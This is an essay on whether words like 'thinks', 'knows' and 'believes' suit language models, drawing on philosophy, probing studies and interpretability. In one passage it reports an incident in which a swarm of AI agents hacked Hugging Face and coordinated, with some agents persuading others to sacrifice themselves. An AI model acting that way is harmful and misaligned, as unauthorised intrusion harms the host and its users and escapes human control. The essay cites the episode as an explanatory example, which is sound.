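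This is a good reason for care, though Dijkstra only asserts the premise about negligible analogies. The premise is plainly right about amoebae, but it is the point in dispute for language models, and he could not have settled that in 1985. He also applied the principle to "cause" and "effect". He held that even these words come from our experience of acting on purpose, as when someone tips a bottle to pour wine, and that they have little place in descriptions of inanimate things. Anyone who followed him that far would have to give up the most useful experiments on language models, in which researchers change an activation and look for the effect, even though a word that first described human action can become precise enough for science.

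Dijkstra's practical complaint was that anthropomorphism produced bad programs. He walked out of a lecture after hearing the words "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", said about two components of a computer network. He argued that engineers who picture components as people try to follow what each one does from moment to moment, and soon there are too many possible sequences to follow. He wanted them to treat the program's text as a mathematical object and reason about it without imagining it running. That advice is hard to follow with a trained network. Researchers can read all the weights, but nobody wrote them to a specification they could be checked against, so researchers have little choice but to run the network and observe what it does.

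Dijkstra also remarked that "Can machines think?" is about as relevant as "Can submarines swim?" English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but that convention doesn't affect what submarines do. If "think" is similar, then saying that a model thinks is an odd use of English rather than a factual error, and critics can object only to the word's connotations.

### "Twinkle twinkle"

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a language model only predicts which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the text that people have published. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the likely continuation is "Neil Armstrong", which is a fact about the world. For "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it is "the Shire", which is true only in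 Tolkien's novels. For "Twinkle twinkle", it is "little star", which is how the rhyme goes. These differences matter to people, but the model performs the same operation each time.

Shanahan grants that a model in some sense "knows" that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", since it assigns that token a high probability. But this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also "know" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

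Shanahan distinguishes a chatbot from the bare model inside it. In the simple system he describes, software places the user's question in a script whose earlier lines show a knowledgeable assistant answering questions, and the model continues the assistant's part. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether this whole system has beliefs, whereas asking that of the bare model is a category mistake. He still concludes that the simple chatbot has no beliefs. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask somebody or argue the point, and may change their mind, but the chatbot can do none of this. Shanahan doesn't object to casually saying that the chatbot "knew" the answer, as long as everyone takes it as a turn of phrase. He counts this as an instance of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

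The usual reply is that the training task does not determine what a network learns to compute. A network may predict text about places by representing where those places are. The taxi network was trained only to predict the next step of a ride, yet it tracked the taxi's position. "It only predicts the next token" correctly describes the output but doesn't explain how the network produces it.

The description of the output is also somewhat out of date. Shanahan argued that later training on human judgements changes the question only slightly, from which words are likely to which words are likely and would also please the raters. Developers now also reward models for answers that software has checked, such as correct sums or code that passes its tests. A model trained this way still produces a probability for each token, but the tokens it makes likely can differ greatly from what people have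 tended to write.

Shanahan anticipated the point about mechanisms. He answered that whatever a bare model develops internally cannot by itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has nothing outside the text to check the sentence against. If Loughborough became a city tomorrow, the model would still be more likely to output "market town" until someone retrained it, however good its internal map was. The point about mechanisms therefore answers anyone who infers from the training task that models contain nothing like a map, but it does not meet Shanahan's condition that a believer must be able to find out that it is wrong.

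That condition rules out fewer systems than it used to. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ranks systems by how comfortably the word "belief" fits them. The bare model ranks lowest because it is passive. A chatbot ranks higher because it exhibits behavior, but it can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. Next come models that take in images, then those that fetch web pages or run code, and finally those that control a robot or a character in a virtual world. Shanahan writes that the need for caution "gradually lessens" from the bottom of this ranking to the top.

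He presents this as a clarification. Readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs, and he says he never held that view. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them where it would be for a person. He also regrets writing that intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as".

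His emphasis seems to have shifted, though. In 2022 he concluded that people should be "just as cautious" in describing robots that use a language model to choose their actions as in describing systems without a body. Two years later, he thought embodied systems needed the least caution. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, also calls current models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'", a 2021 phrase for systems that stitch words together without regard to meaning.

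Many assistants can now search the web, run code and read images, which puts them well above the simple chatbot on Shanahan's scale. If one of them has just looked up Loughborough, "it thinks Loughborough is a town" needs fewer caveats than it would have in 2022. The sentence by De Sabbata and colleagues still needs most of those caveats, because they gave Mistral no tools and nothing to look up.

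Their sentence can also be defended in another way, because "think" covers reasoning as well as belief. Someone who thinks that Burundi is south of Rwanda has a belief, while someone thinking about Burundi is going through a process and may not have reached a conclusion. Shanahan finds reasoning harder to rule out. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent it from reasoning. The question is whether its computation follows the logic. Shanahan writes that we could fully trust the arguments of a model working alone only by reverse engineering it and finding a mechanism that follows the logic. Knowing the internal mechanism would go a long way towards settling whether a model reasons, although it could not settle whether the model has beliefs.

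### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller's objection applies to thinking about a place as much as to having beliefs about it, since they doubt that the place name means anything to the model. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and communicative intent as what a speaker wants to get across. Meaning is then a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair (e, i) matches an expression with an intent it can convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves a window. Text contains only the e's, so a system that trains on text alone is like someone trying to learn a two-column table from one of its columns.

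To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. He manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in response to similar messages. A is satisfied because she assumes that whoever wrote the words meant them. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't understand what she is talking about and cannot help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and it produced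 the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller's story predicts that a system with access only to text will fail when someone needs help with a new problem in the real world. This prediction has not held up well, since current assistants readily give advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But even without understanding in their sense, a network can learn general patterns that produce sensible answers to new questions.

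The definition of meaning is harder to refute. Bender and Koller considered a hypothetical system that was trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, and became as good at translating as ordinary systems. They admitted that this would seem to contradict them, and proposed concluding that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They can use the word that way, but if no performance would count as evidence of understanding, then a listener learns very little from "the model does not understand" about what the model will get wrong.

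They could also say that their argument doesn't cover current assistants. It concerns systems trained only to predict strings of text, and they expressly exempt training data that connects text to something else, as photographs and unit tests can. Unit tests are short checks in which programmers state what code should output for a given input, so they connect a program's text to what the program does. Developers commonly train today's assistants on captioned images, people's ratings and the results of running code. The argument therefore doesn't show that such assistants lack meaning, and the assistants' successes don't strictly refute it.

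The extra data may not fully supply a word's meaning. Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a model may link the word "dog" to something that often appears with dogs in pictures, such as a kennel. It would then output "dog" when given a picture of an empty kennel. This problem is a matter of degree, and researchers can test for it with pictures of kennels.

Another reply to Bender and Koller is that a model can learn more from text than they allowed. They accepted that internal representations capture how similar words are in meaning, but called this only a weak reflection of meaning. But probes located places far more accurately from Llama-2-7B's activations than from word vectors, so a network can evidently extract more from text than the simplest word statistics capture.

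A map learned from text still has other gaps. From enough telegraph messages, the octopus might work out that the spring is close to the beach and the hill is far from both. He could draw a fair plan of the island and answer questions about distances, but not recognise a hill if he saw one. The probing results support the view that text can teach how things are related, but not that it can teach what the things are. This may matter less for geography, since much of it is about how places are related. Most people who have never been to Loughborough also know it only from what they have read or heard, though they have seen other towns.

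Bender and Koller also cite evidence that children learn language by interacting with people who are attending to the same things. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for example, did not pick up German from it. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show that a network which processes vastly more text has to learn the same way.

### What "attention" brought with it

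Critics can object to where the words come from without taking a position on what models do. In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Floridi and the neuroscientist Nobre observe that a new science lacks words for what it studies and borrows them from neighbouring fields. AI took "neuron", "memory", "learning", "attention" and "hallucination" from the sciences of brain and mind. Each word carries over some related concepts from its original field as "baggage". Once people speak of machine learning, for example, they start to wonder whether machines learn as animals do, and they look for similarities.

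The field's own name is an example. In a 1973 debate that Floridi and Nobre quote, John McCarthy recalled inventing the term "artificial intelligence" while seeking money for a 1956 summer study. He had earlier helped collect papers for a volume with the more cautious title "Automata Studies", and was disappointed that the papers he received were about automata. According to McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's alternative, "complex information processing", failed because everybody could say that their information was complex too. Floridi and Nobre rightly call the choice of "artificial intelligence" a marketing move, but McCarthy's story also shows that a neutral name may not tell people what the work is about.

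Their most detailed case is "attention". In psychology, it refers to the ways in which a brain gives priority to signals that matter for what the person or animal is doing. In a language model, it refers to a calculation. For each earlier token j, the network computes a score sⱼ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The attention formula in a language model gives each token a weight, then mixes numbers computed from the tokens in those proportions. Floridi and Nobre call the similarities between this and human attention "superficial and negligible". That seems too strong, since both give some inputs more influence than others. But Floridi and Nobre are right that the formula contains nothing corresponding to the awareness or effort that the everyday word "attention" suggests.

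The obvious reply is that borrowed words change their meaning. Floridi and Nobre themselves trace "alcohol" to an Arabic word for a fine powder used as eyeliner, and that origin doesn't confuse chemists. They are hopeful that technical meanings correct themselves as knowledge advances, and they think trying to reform the language would be futile. Queloz takes a more favourable view of the borrowing in *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*. He treats mental words for AI as metaphors that extend our ways of thinking about biological minds to artificial ones, and as an example of how concepts adapt.

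A word can lose its old meaning more easily when it has acquired a new one. A reader misled by "attention" can look up the formula, but "thinks" has no formula, so a reader who meets "how LLMs think about geographic information" has only the ordinary meaning to go on. Bender and Koller ask researchers who intend words like "understand" as technical terms to define them explicitly, and De Sabbata and colleagues use "think" without defining it. The argument from borrowing is therefore stronger against "thinks" than against the words that Floridi and Nobre chose. However, Floridi and Nobre don't provide evidence that readers draw the wrong conclusions.

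Psychologists and neuroscientists have also borrowed from computer science and information theory, which supplied many of the terms they use to describe brains, such as encoding, channels and information processing. Dijkstra complained in 1985 that people who spoke of machines as humans also came to speak of humans as machines. Floridi and Nobre think the two habits reinforce each other, because an impoverished picture of the mind makes it easier to believe that a computer has a mind. A defender of mental verbs could instead argue that if psychologists define memory as storing and retrieving information, then a machine that does so literally has memory by their definition. The disagreement is then over whether such definitions can capture what matters about minds. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, tend to think so.

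### One speaker or many

"ChatGPT thinks San Diego is relaxed" attributes to a single subject an opinion that presumably lasts until something changes it. Critics can object that a language model isn't a subject of this sort.

Shanahan uses an example to make a point about training that also shows how "thinks" can claim too much. Half the public adores an invented politician, Boris Frump, and the other half detests him. Before further training, a model given "Boris Frump is a" might assign equal probability to a lavish compliment and a crude insult, and the software would pick one at random. A journalist who saw only the compliment might report that the model admires him. But the model represents what a huge number of people have written, and Shanahan points out that the result doesn't resemble any one person, even an average one. Further training can make "a well-known politician" the most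 likely continuation, and the answers will then be more consistent because the raters preferred one kind of answer.

Rewording a question tests how far such consistency goes. People attribute beliefs to one another partly because a belief helps predict what someone will say in many different situations. Somebody who believes that the Ajay River is north of the Salar de Arizaro should deny that the river is south of the Salar and agree that the Salar is south of the river. In the trials by Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always denied that the river is south of the Salar, but it also usually denied that the Salar is south of the river. Anyone who used the belief to predict its answers to the reworded question would usually have been wrong.

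Arcuschin and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a failure, and it is not typical of the model's answers. Even Gemini's wrong answer correctly put the two places on different continents, so the model may well have been consistent about where they are, even though it compared them inconsistently. A critic can reject "Gemini thinks the Salar is south of the river" on this evidence without rejecting "Gemini thinks the Salar is in Argentina". Testing the second claim would require its own set of reworded questions.

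People's answers also change with the wording of a question. Survey researchers have long known that respondents are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. Nobody concludes from this that the respondents have no beliefs, but researchers do hesitate to credit them with a firm opinion on that topic. The same standard seems fair for a model. Inconsistency is a reason to avoid "thinks that" on topics where the model's answers change with the wording, and a weaker reason where they stay the same.

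The objection is weaker still against "thinks about". A person can think about Loughborough for two seconds and never again, so the phrase doesn't imply a lasting opinion. It does imply that someone or something is doing the thinking. If the thinker is a single conversation, opposite answers in two conversations are no more inconsistent than a disagreement between two people. But "Gemini thinks" would then mislead in another way, because readers will take "Gemini" to mean the product that everyone uses, when the opinion may have belonged to only one conversation.

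## On what grounds can "thinks", "knows" or "believes" be accurate?

People who defend mental verbs for language models appeal to how well the verbs predict a model's behavior, the role an internal state plays, what researchers can read from the model's activations, or what the model has achieved. A verb can be justified on one of these grounds but not on another.

### Predicting a thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people apply physics to its parts. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what it was built to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then they predict that it will act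 on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program can't work out its next move from its code, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them.

The obvious objection is that thermostats would then have beliefs too. People can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. John McCarthy was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle thought that anyone tempted by this view of the mind should consider that consequence.

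Dennett accepted the comparison with a thermostat but thought it did little harm. A thermostat has so few states that nothing ties them to temperature in particular. The same device could be attached to a valve to control the water level in a tank, and its states would serve equally well as "beliefs" about water. If engineers gave it cameras to watch people shiver and a way to order its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit, until it could only be a system for heating a building. Dennett saw no sharp point in this process at which real belief begins. He also noted that treating a lectern as an agent that wants to stay put tells us nothing new. The same is nearly true of the thermostat, since we can predict everything it does from how it was designed to work. For a language model, then, it matters whether attributing beliefs helps us predict outputs that we would miss with a simpler description.

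Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that describing agents in human terms helps explain their behaviour. His example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke writes that people who see the agents as broadly human-like can explain all this "out of the box", while people who see them as ordinary programs need a new theory for each behaviour. He doesn't infer that the agents are conscious. Hamlet isn't sentient, but we can reasonably say that he wants justice. Similarly, "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than a remark about multiplying numbers.

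The Stockfish example supports Dennett better than it supports Goedecke. Nobody predicts Stockfish by treating it as human-like, because a human-like player would get tired and blunder. Treating something as rational gives different predictions from treating it as human wherever people are irrational. Goedecke also explains the incident after the event, though he says that people who thought of AI as human-like had predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. A model trained on human writing might well produce loyal behavior and quarrels among agents without having anything like loyalty. Goedecke replies in a footnote that anyone who says this agrees with him without knowing it. That is fair as far as prediction goes, but it means his conclusion claims little about what is inside the models.

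*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports a stricter test, with predictions that could fail. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they asked three questions about how probable something was, in different formats, and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

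Some of the decisions were the same problem presented in different forms. Suppose a bet wins r points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. Someone who gives the player a probability p of being the werewolf expects to gain rp − (1 − p), which is above zero when p > 1/(r + 1). If r is 2, the bet is worth taking when p is above one third. An instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds one third sets the same threshold, and so does a warning that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as making a false accusation.

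If a model has a single degree of belief, z, about each case, then z should predict all its answers about that case. For the yes-or-no decisions, the researchers assumed that

log[P(yes) / P(no)] = a + b × log[z / (1 − z)]

where a and b are fixed for each question and b is above zero, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of their variation. Weaker models did much worse, and some of them demanded a higher probability when the same decision came as a bet. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, a version of the formula fitted to two domains also predicted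 decisions in the third.

Basing many answers on a single number is not enough to show belief. A kidney-risk calculator that computes one probability and compares it with various thresholds would do perfectly on the medical cases, and nobody would credit it with beliefs. The transfer between domains is stronger evidence, because no such calculator can also judge who is lying in a game. Dennett imagined enriching a thermostat in roughly this way. But every task was a single decision about a yes-or-no fact, and the researchers grant that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that models have beliefs.

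The philosopher David Chalmers offers such a sceptic a compromise in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the systems people talk to. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the belief, whether or not it really has that belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too. Congdon complains that the compromise leaves open the question that matters, which is whether a language model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

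### The role of a belief

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. We could predict this machine's behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance, yet most people judge that it has no thoughts. If they are right, good predictions are not enough to show that a machine thinks, and how it produces its answers also matters. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally machines of this sort, since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

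Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as anything that pumps blood around a body can serve as a heart, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. On a typical account, a belief is a state that evidence tends to produce, that leads to further beliefs by inference, and that combines with desires to produce actions. Someone who believes that Loughborough is in Leicestershire may have learned it from a map, will infer that Loughborough is in England, and will head for Leicestershire if she wants to visit Loughborough.

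One of the clearest examples in a language model is closer to an intention than to a belief. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, and then steered each word towards a line that could end in "rabbit". The state formed before the action, directed it, and brought about the outcome it represented, and Beckmann and Butlin consider these the essential functions of an intention.

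The functional account also separates "knows" from "is thinking about". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, whereas actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia happens at a particular time. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode lasting states and the activations momentary ones. "Mistral knows that Loughborough is a market town" would then be a claim about the model's weights, and could be true while nobody was running it. "Mistral is thinking about Loughborough" would be a claim about its activations during one computation, which are what De Sabbata and colleagues recorded.

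Functionalists struggle to decide how much detail to put into the role that defines a belief. If a belief is any state that carries information and affects what a system does, then thermostats have beliefs. If the role includes everything that beliefs do in people, such as being open to correction by observation, then many animals and perhaps all machines are excluded. Block called the first mistake liberalism and the second chauvinism. Shanahan requires a believer to be able to find out that it is wrong, which falls somewhere between the two. He and his opponents can agree about every activation in a chatbot and still disagree about whether it has beliefs, because they require different roles. Chalmers expects several notions to be near the ordinary word, which he labels belief1, belief2 and so on, and thinks that disputes over which is really belief are at least partly verbal.

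Searle would deny that filling a functional role is enough for understanding, however the role was specified. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The man does the job of a program perfectly and still understands no Chinese. Functionalists usually reply that the whole system of man, rules and room would understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands it though no single neuron in their brain does. People's intuitions differ, and no measurement of a language model so far would settle the question.

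### Four conditions for a latitude probe

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make part of the functional account testable. They ask what researchers would have to find among a model's activations before calling it a belief. They look for an internal marker of truth, a pattern that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They give four conditions, which a marker can meet to varying degrees.

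Accuracy means that the marker is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. This is a weak test by itself. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts, but none of those sentences contained a negation, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". With negations added, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes had presumably found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

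Coherence means that the marker is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording. For example, it should have the same value for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that the marker can be read the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, since the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Use means that the model relies on the marker, so flipping it from true to false makes the model's answers worse.

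A probe that reads a city's latitude finds a number, not a verdict on a sentence, so the conditions need some adaptation.

| Condition | What it would require of latitude | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings close to the truth for places the model should know | Met on a world scale (R² of 0.91 for location in the largest Llama 2), but not within New York City (0.36) |
| Coherence | The same reading for "Palermo" and "the capital of Sicily", and readings that agree with the model's statements about which place is further north | Untested, since the probes read names one at a time |
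| Uniformity | One probe that works everywhere | Partly met when researchers left a country out of the probe's training; not met when they left out a continent |
| Use | Answers that change to match when researchers change the encoded latitude | Untested in Llama 2; in the smaller GPT-Neo, giving Tokyo the location of Buenos Aires shifted a classifier's scores but not its answer |

Only the accuracy condition is clearly met, and only at a coarse scale. Even a probe that met all four conditions would not be enough for belief. A satnav stores accurate latitudes for thousands of towns in a single format and uses them to choose a route. It would do better than Llama 2 in every row of the table, but hardly anyone thinks it believes anything. The original conditions are more demanding because a marker of truth has to work for cities, numbers and people alike, whereas a stored latitude only has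 to represent latitude.

Failing the conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks beliefs either. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that people explained one another's actions by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which makes a marker useful to researchers. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

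Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees, it might represent flies and be mistaken about the bees, or it might represent "flies or bees" and never be mistaken. Philosophers usually decide between these by asking what evolution or learning selected the state to do. Once researchers have settled what a state represents, they can test whether a wrong answer came from a wrong representation. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Prescot is east of Todmorden. Researchers could check whether a probe reads the wrong longitudes from the model's activations, correct them there, and see whether the answer changes. If it did, "the model thought Prescot was further east" would describe the cause of the error quite well.

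A latitude is also less than a thought, because a thought attributes something to a place. Chalmers argues that researchers need to find propositions, and attitudes towards them, as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. As a long-term aim, he proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list an AI's goals and judgements as they occur. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

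Chalmers reviews the available methods and finds partial successes. Researchers edited GPT-J's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit worked in only one direction. When Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own features. A borough's feature shows that the borough has come up, but not what the model takes to be true of it. The feature that De Sabbata and colleagues found for southern Italy is likewise evidence of a concept at most, and saying that a model "thinks that Palermo is in the south" would require evidence of a proposition.

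### What a proof is evidence of

Descartes wrote that no machine could arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever was said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. Language models now do this, and Millière and Buckner report that the models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) observes that some people infer from this that the models think, others say that the models pass the test without being intelligent, and still others deny that they have passed it.

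Mathematics strengthens the argument from achievement. Goedecke recalls that in 2024 and 2025, people reported a proof by a language model once or twice a year and argued over whether it counted as real mathematical innovation. In 2026, AI has solved so many long-standing problems that he calls the results "a flood".

When a person solves one of these problems, we infer that she was thinking because we know that people have no other way to solve them, but a machine might. Millière and Buckner treat a system's performance as evidence of an underlying ability that further facts can overturn, because systems are sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with the help of a search through some 200 million positions a second, which is not how its opponent played.

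A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and it cannot have found one by trying every possibility. If each step of a proof allowed 100 continuations, there would be 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible proofs of 50 steps, far more than any computer could check. Something must pick out the promising steps, and people say that mathematicians who do this well have insight.

So the process is selective and works on problems that are new to it, which is much of what people mean by reasoning. But a proof doesn't reveal how the selection works, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however it was found. Mathematicians may also have done some of the thinking, since models train on their writing. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this doesn't show that the AI did no reasoning, but it makes it harder to tell from the achievement how much it did.

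The argument also applies only to systems with such achievements, so it doesn't support a claim about models in general, such as "LLMs think about geographic information". Mistral-7B, for example, has no such achievements.

### Which thing would be doing the thinking?

To justify saying "ChatGPT thinks", we also need to identify what is doing the thinking. Beckmann and Butlin explain why Chalmers rejects the most obvious candidate, the model itself. The model is a set of weights, an abstract object that does nothing until a computer runs it. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it can produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, on machines that are each handling many other conversations at once.

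Another candidate is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever computers it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next even though computers around the world implement it. A product can switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before.

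Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a switch loses too much of the earlier computation. When Llama 3 70B computes what should follow the first hundred tokens of a text, it can draw on all of them through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. That makes 64,000 connections (8 × 80 × 100), each carrying 128 numbers. A different model taking over would receive only the text and have to recompute everything with its own weights. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the plan to end on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that the conversation would then contain two successive minds, if any.

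The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation with a single model contains no lasting mind, because only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next. He calls the persisting conversational partner an illusion. The 64,000 connections are good evidence against the claim that so little is carried over, but they don't show that what is carried over amounts to a mind, since ordinary programs also pass many numbers from one step to the next.

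The assistant character is another candidate for the thing that thinks, knows or believes. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had led Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B model to present itself as a conscious being. They changed the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, by about 15 percent in some layers, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a "language model". The character therefore depends partly on activations that persist through the conversation, not only on the words the user can see. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a mind might consist of one such character within one conversation, or of the mechanisms behind that character wherever the model adopts it.

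Keeling and Street (2026) also argue, against Birch, that characters can have beliefs and desires. They regard a character as what Dennett called a real pattern, which counts as real because it supports predictions. Congdon's objection to quasi-beliefs applies here too. He argues that if one prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and reverse what it seems to believe, the belief was only a prediction that depended heavily on context. Whether this objection succeeds may depend on how deep the change goes. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models played Charles Darwin convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly malicious altered those representations more widely. A model playing Darwin can therefore produce sentences that its activations represent as false, in which case "it believes" would be true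 of the character but not of the network.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* measures how much a model's answers depend on the instance. The researchers had two models reason about a case in writing five times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Instances of the same model therefore have much in common, as one would expect from their shared weights, but they also diverge as they reason.

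The right subject may depend on the verb. "Knows" suits the weights best, because knowledge lasts between conversations. "Is thinking about" suits an instance, and "wants" or "likes" usually suits a character.

### Panting chimpanzees

Researchers on animal minds have long worried about attributing too little to animals as well as too much. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to recognise human-like traits in other animals. He made fun of scientists who wrote of a tickled chimpanzee's "vocalized panting" because they would not call it laughter. His main argument was that when closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest evolutionary explanation is that their mental processes are also similar.

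That argument doesn't apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us. They resemble people because they trained on what people wrote, and such training could produce human-sounding text by a process quite different from ours. But people use "it only predicts the next token" as they use the panting, to rule out any other description. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy.

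Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an inflated picture of what humans can do. It is easy to make the same mistake with language models. People also contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only that beliefs be coherent enough for the word "belief" to be useful. Chalmers similarly points out that people give many wrong answers without anyone concluding that they have no beliefs. A failure may also have a cause unrelated to the ability in question. Models don't receive text as individual letters, so one that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may still be able to count.

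Denying that a model thinks, knows or believes something is unjustified when the denial rests on a standard that the critic would not apply to a person. Many denials do use the same standard for both. For example, someone might say that Mistral-7B doesn't know where England's electoral wards are because its yes-or-no answers were about as accurate as random guesses, and they would say the same of a person who answered that way.

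## How do interpretability researchers name what they find?

Anyone who defends "believes" or "intends" by pointing to the role an internal state plays needs to know what particular activations do. Interpretability researchers investigate this, and they also have to name what they find.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and keep the passages in which a feature is most active. A person or another language model reads these passages and proposes a label, such as "Texas". To test the label, someone uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Finally, the researchers raise or lower the feature's value and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

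Researchers can only notice what a feature responds to in the text they choose to test. De Sabbata and colleagues gave Mistral only place names, so a feature they describe as highly active throughout southern Italy might be just as active for aubergine recipes. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, researchers lost faith in labels for single neurons partly because the explanations changed with the dataset. This problem matters most when people want to use labels to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares this and other purposes of interpretability with recent results.

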